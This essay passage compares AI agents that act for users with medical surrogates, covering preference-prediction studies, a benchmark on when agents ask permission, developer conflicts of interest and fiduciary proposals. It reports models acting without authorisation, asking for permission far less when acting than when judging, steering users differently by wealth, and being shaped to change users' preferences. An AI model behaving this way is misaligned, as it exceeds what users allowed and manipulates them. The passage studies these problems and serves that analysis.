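In *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024) take this as a reason to stop treating a person's preferences as the target. They argue that people construct their preferences from reasons and values, and that those preferences shift with context. They propose that a general assistant instead follow the standards of a good assistant, negotiated by everyone with a stake in them. These standards give an agent some guidance when the user's preferences don't settle what to do, much as the best-interests standard does for a surrogate. The standards also carry the same danger, because whoever sets them gains some power over the user.

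*Preference Reasoning under Indeterminacy in Large Language Models* (2026) found that frontier models systematically fail to tell when a user's stated preferences determine an action and when they do not. It warns that an agent may therefore take actions the user never authorised and present them as her wishes. Agents need to be able to say that they don't know what the user wants, as a surrogate can about a patient.

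Anthropic trains its Claude models using a constitution, published in January 2026, that covers how to interpret a user's wishes. Under it, Claude should consider what the user is asking for, the aim behind the request, and the unstated standards a good answer should meet. It should read requests neither too literally nor too liberally, avoid assuming too much about what the user "really" wants, and ask when a request is genuinely ambiguous. If Claude disagrees with how the user wants something done, it may voice its concern but should normally respect her choice. It should also give weight to her long-term wellbeing.

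Under the constitution, Claude should balance these considerations instead of working through them in order, which is closer to the English best interests test than to the American sequence of standards. The difference matters less for users than for patients, because a user can object. Written rules do not guarantee behaviour, and Claude Opus 4.8 showed the largest wealth effect of any model across the three kinds of purchase that Priyanshu and colleagues tested.

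### Whose preferences fill the gap

Surrogates who don't know what a patient wants tend to start from what they would want themselves. Language models can rely on their defaults in a similar way. *Remembered as Brief* (2026) tested several models on 20 questions whose answers depend on the user's priorities, such as whether to buy term or whole life insurance. A good assistant would explain the trade-off. When the assistant's stored memory of the user contained nothing relevant, only 0% to 3% of answers chose for the user without explaining it. When the memory recorded that the user liked short answers, the share rose to 38% for a Gemini model and 33% for a DeepSeek model, but was only 3% for another model, Luna.

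In one answer, a model advised a user with two young children to take the train to Edinburgh because it had a lower carbon footprint and was usually easier with children. Both reasons are sensible, but the user might have cared more about the fare or the time. In such cases, a preference about answer length had turned into a decision about values without the user being able to see it. Claire's own view of ventilators is at least some evidence of her mother's, because they share a family and an upbringing. A model's default has no such connection to any particular user, although it may resemble what many people would say.

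A default also affects everyone who uses the model. Suppose a million people face a choice on which 80% prefer the first option. A model that always picks that option is wrong for 200,000 people, and it will probably be wrong for many of the same people whenever a similar choice comes up. A million relatives who were each right 80% of the time would make as many mistakes, but different families would make them for different reasons. Changing provider may not help. Priyanshu and colleagues found correlations of 0.74 to 0.95 between models from the GPT, Gemini and Qwen families in how much they steered each imaginary user.

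One advantage of this uniformity is that a developer can look for the pattern across all its users and correct it for everyone with one update. No one could correct the judgments of a million families this way. Such a check most helps people whose wishes differ from the majority's, but they hardly show up in an average.

### What "85%" measures

If agents are to act on guesses, the accuracy of those guesses matters. The figure most often quoted in favour of personal simulation is 85%, which Earp and colleagues cite as the accuracy with which a model predicted people's preferences, attitudes and values. It comes from *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion*, by Park, Zou and colleagues (2024). They interviewed 1,052 American adults for two hours each, put each transcript into a language model's prompt, and had the model answer survey questions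 as the person interviewed.

According to Stanford HAI, the university's institute for human-centred AI, the model matched people's answers 85% as accurately as they matched their own answers two weeks later, which is different from matching 85 answers in every 100. In the version of the study that Park and colleagues released in November 2026, simulations based on interviews were right 69.4% of the time, and people agreed with their own earlier answers 79.5% of the time, a ratio of 87%. *Synthetic Personalities* (2026), which discusses an intermediate version, gives 83% for interviews alone, 86% for interviews plus survey answers, and 74% for a simulation that had only demographic facts. So a model that knew little more than a person's age, sex and politics would score about three-quarters on this scale. The maximum possible score is not 100%, for the same reason as with surrogates.

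The second large test, reported in *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors* (Peng, Gui and colleagues, 2025), is less encouraging. The researchers built "digital twins" of people who had each answered more than 500 questions about their personality, finances, reasoning and background. They then ran 19 new studies with the same people, on subjects from privacy to luxury goods, and compared people's responses with those of their twins.

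| What the prediction used | Park and colleagues: standard survey questions | Peng and colleagues: 19 new studies |
|---|---|---|
| Random answers | – | 62.9% |
| A language model with no personal information | – | 73.4% |
| Demographic facts only | 60.4% | 74.6% |
| The person's answers to other questions | 69.3% | 74.8% |
| A two-hour interview | 69.4% | – |
| The interview and the answers | 72.8% | – |

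The two columns use different measures. Peng and colleagues gave credit for near misses, so a twin that answered 6 on a seven-point scale when the person had answered 5 scored 83%. That is why random answers do so well. On this measure, adding hundreds of personal answers to demographic facts improved predictions by 0.2 points, a difference that could easily be chance. The personal answers helped more with telling people apart, raising the correlation between twins' and people's responses from 0.15 to 0.20, but both correlations are weak. The twins also tended to be too similar to one another, to follow stereotypes and to behave more rationally than real people.

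The prediction with no personal information corresponds to the majority baseline, and it achieved most of the twins' apparent accuracy, just as the majority baseline did for surrogates. An assistant that has read a user's messages for months may therefore have learned much less about her wishes than she assumes. More information sometimes helps, though. In the flight tests, Claude Opus 4.8 steered wealthy and poorer users to prices $248 apart after reading two emails, but only $59 apart when it could read the whole inbox.

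Park and colleagues found that personal information clearly improved predictions, but Peng and colleagues suggest one reason to be cautious about such results. If the validation questions resemble the material about the person, the test is easier than predicting something new. The open-weight model that did best in Park's study, scoring 75.2%, had trained on other participants' answers to the same questions it was predicting. An agent has no such answers to learn from when it faces a choice its user did not foresee. Interviews and survey answers also did not improve Park's predictions of economic choices with real money at stake, which are among the choices that users most want agents to make for them.

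Simulations may improve, but an agent that is right seven times in ten should not spend its user's money without asking. A user who hears "85% accurate" may not realise that the figure means roughly seven times in ten.

### When to ask

An agent needs much less of this accuracy because it can ask. Let *p* be the probability that the user wants an action, *H* the harm if she does not, and *A* the annoyance of being interrupted, with both *H* and *A* in dollars. The expected harm of acting without asking is (1 − *p*) × *H*, so the agent should ask whenever this is greater than *A*. Suppose the agent is 95% sure and *A* is 50 cents. Booking a table that she can cancel might do $5 of harm if she doesn't want it. The expected harm is 25 cents, so the agent can go ahead. Giving her address to a stranger might do $200 of harm. The expected harm is $10, so the agent should ask. Claire and Martin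 cannot ask, which is why their accuracy matters so much.

The calculation treats each question separately and assumes that the user reads it. *Security and Privacy in Agentic AI* (2026) argues that seeking consent for every decision is likely to fail, as it did with website cookie banners, which people learned to click away. Each needless question makes the answer to the next one less reliable. If an agent asked Robb about every table and every train, he might approve the visit without thinking about it.

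So designers have to limit how often an agent asks the user questions, and the obvious approach is to ask before actions that are hard to undo. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners who use agents, found that they care whether an action matches what they wanted, whether they can undo it, and whether they can work out afterwards what happened. But some actions look more reversible than they are. *Security and Privacy in Agentic AI* gives the example of an agent that shares a user's address while trying to book a restaurant. The booking fails and the agent moves on to another restaurant, but the first one still has the address.

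*DelegationBench* (Pochampally, 2026) measures how well agents judge such cases. It has 156 short scenarios in which a model can act, ask for permission, ask for a missing fact, or refuse. In 48 matched pairs, only one feature is meant to change, such as whether a deleted file goes to the Trash or disappears for good. All ten models chose to act less often when the action was irreversible, by 17 to 63 percentage points. Whether other people would see the result made almost no difference for most models. Each feature had only 12 pairs, but Muse's mistake also concerned what another person would learn.

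Models behaved worse than they said they would. When Pochampally gave them some of the scenarios as tasks to carry out with simulated tools, every model stopped to ask less often than it had when judging a proposed action. For one model the rate fell from 47.5% to 4.2%. Surrogate studies are hard to interpret because answers to a questionnaire can differ from decisions at the bedside, but with models researchers can observe both. When the rules were explicit, the three models that Pochampally tested followed them at least 97% of the time. A fixed rule such as "never give out my address without asking" may therefore protect a user better than the agent's estimate of whether she would mind.

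The benchmark is another example of why a score needs a baseline. Pochampally wrote a crude rule that looked for risky words, and it agreed with human judges on 69% of scenarios, more often than eight of the ten models. But the rule's decision changed in only nine of the 48 matched pairs (about 19%), while the models' decisions changed in 46% to 71% of pairs. Pochampally wrote the rule after seeing the scenarios, so the comparison with the models is not fair, but it does show that a system can agree with people without understanding what they want. The judges were three computer science students who were unanimous on only about half the scenarios, so the standard is also uncertain.

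Users can also correct an agent after the fact, which gives developers evidence that researchers can never get from unconscious patients. But people may change their minds after reading a program's reasons, as some did in the Singapore workshops, so a fair test would record what the user wants before she sees the agent's suggestion.

### The developer's interests

Relatives have interests of their own, as both sides in Terri Schiavo's case suspected, but doctors, other relatives and courts can object if a surrogate puts those interests ahead of the patient's. An AI agent acts for the user, but the company that built it can change how it behaves for reasons the user never learns.

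*AI Alignment and Fiduciary Obligation* (Lange, 2026) identifies two ways in which the company's interests can affect what a user hears. Training on human ratings rewards a model for agreeing with people, and a company that earns money by keeping users has a reason to move them towards preferences that its product can satisfy more easily. An agent might then predict a user's wishes correctly because it had changed them. This could not happen to Irene, because her wishes stopped changing when she lost consciousness. Rising accuracy could therefore mean that the agent has learned what users want or that it has changed what they want. To tell which, a developer would need to know what users wanted before they began relying on the agent.

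Lange proposes treating developers as fiduciaries. A fiduciary is someone, such as a trustee, who has discretion over another person's important interests and so owes that person special duties. Lange argues that a developer takes on this role when it designs an assistant that presents itself as acting for the user and invites long-term reliance. The developer would then owe users loyalty, care, candour and good faith. Loyalty means it must not put its interest in engagement ahead of users' interests, and care means it must look for harms that build up too slowly for a user to notice. Under the duty of candour, it must tell users about important changes to the system, and under the duty of good faith, it must make those changes only for purposes that fit the relationship users entered into.

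The duty of loyalty is stricter than a rule against harming users. A trustee who invests the trust's money in her own business is in breach even if the investment does well, because nobody can rely on a judgment made under that conflict. Lange therefore wants companies to separate the staff responsible for engagement figures from those who decide how the assistant treats people, and to submit training to independent review. A company that cannot keep engagement from shaping the assistant must stop the conflicted activity. This would be severe for many commercial products, and Lange concedes that current methods struggle to prevent that influence.

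*Who Does Your AI Work For?* (Erickson, 2026) makes a similar case by comparing conversational agents with doctors and lawyers, and notes that these agents currently owe users no fiduciary duty. Under such a duty, a chatbot funded by payday lenders would have to disclose that funding before advising on a loan. Erickson considers the objection that an agent bound to serve a user's best interests might refuse to help her buy a vape. He answers that the agent should act as an adviser rather than a moral authority, warning her about the risks but still giving her the information.

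Medicine supports that answer. A doctor owes fiduciary duties to a capable patient and must still accept her refusal of treatment. A duty of loyalty that allowed an agent to override its user for her own good would give software more power over healthy adults than doctors have over capable patients. The proposals have other limits. Lange's may not cover models that people run on their own computers, and it requires a developer to watch users more closely to detect harms that develop slowly. No court or legislature has to adopt either proposal, though a company could follow much of both voluntarily.

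### Where the agent's authority comes from

Claire would have some standing to decide for her mother, Irene, even if Irene had never thought about it, because the law includes daughters on its list of default surrogates. No statute puts an AI agent on that list, and no judge appoints one. Kolt (2025), in *Governing AI Agents*, looks instead to the law of agency, under which a relationship arises when two people agree that one will act on the other's behalf and under the other's control. Kolt gives the example of a user who tells an agent to turn $100,000 into $1 million on a retail website. The instruction does not specify which methods are acceptable or how often the agent must report back.

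If an agent's authority comes only from the user's assent, it has no authority beyond what the user assented to. A surrogate has to decide things the patient never considered, because somebody must, but an agent that reaches such a decision can usually stop. Robb's permission to reply to messages was some evidence, perhaps good evidence, that he wanted a sale, but it did not mean he had agreed to a visit.

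The medical problem and the AI problem overlap when a user loses capacity. Suppose that when Irene collapsed, she had an AI agent that paid her bills and answered her messages. Traditionally, an ordinary agent's authority ends when the person who granted it can no longer decide, which is why American states created powers of attorney that survive incapacity. Irene never signed one. Unless someone told the software about the stroke, it would keep accepting invitations and renewing subscriptions, predicting her wishes from her life before the stroke.
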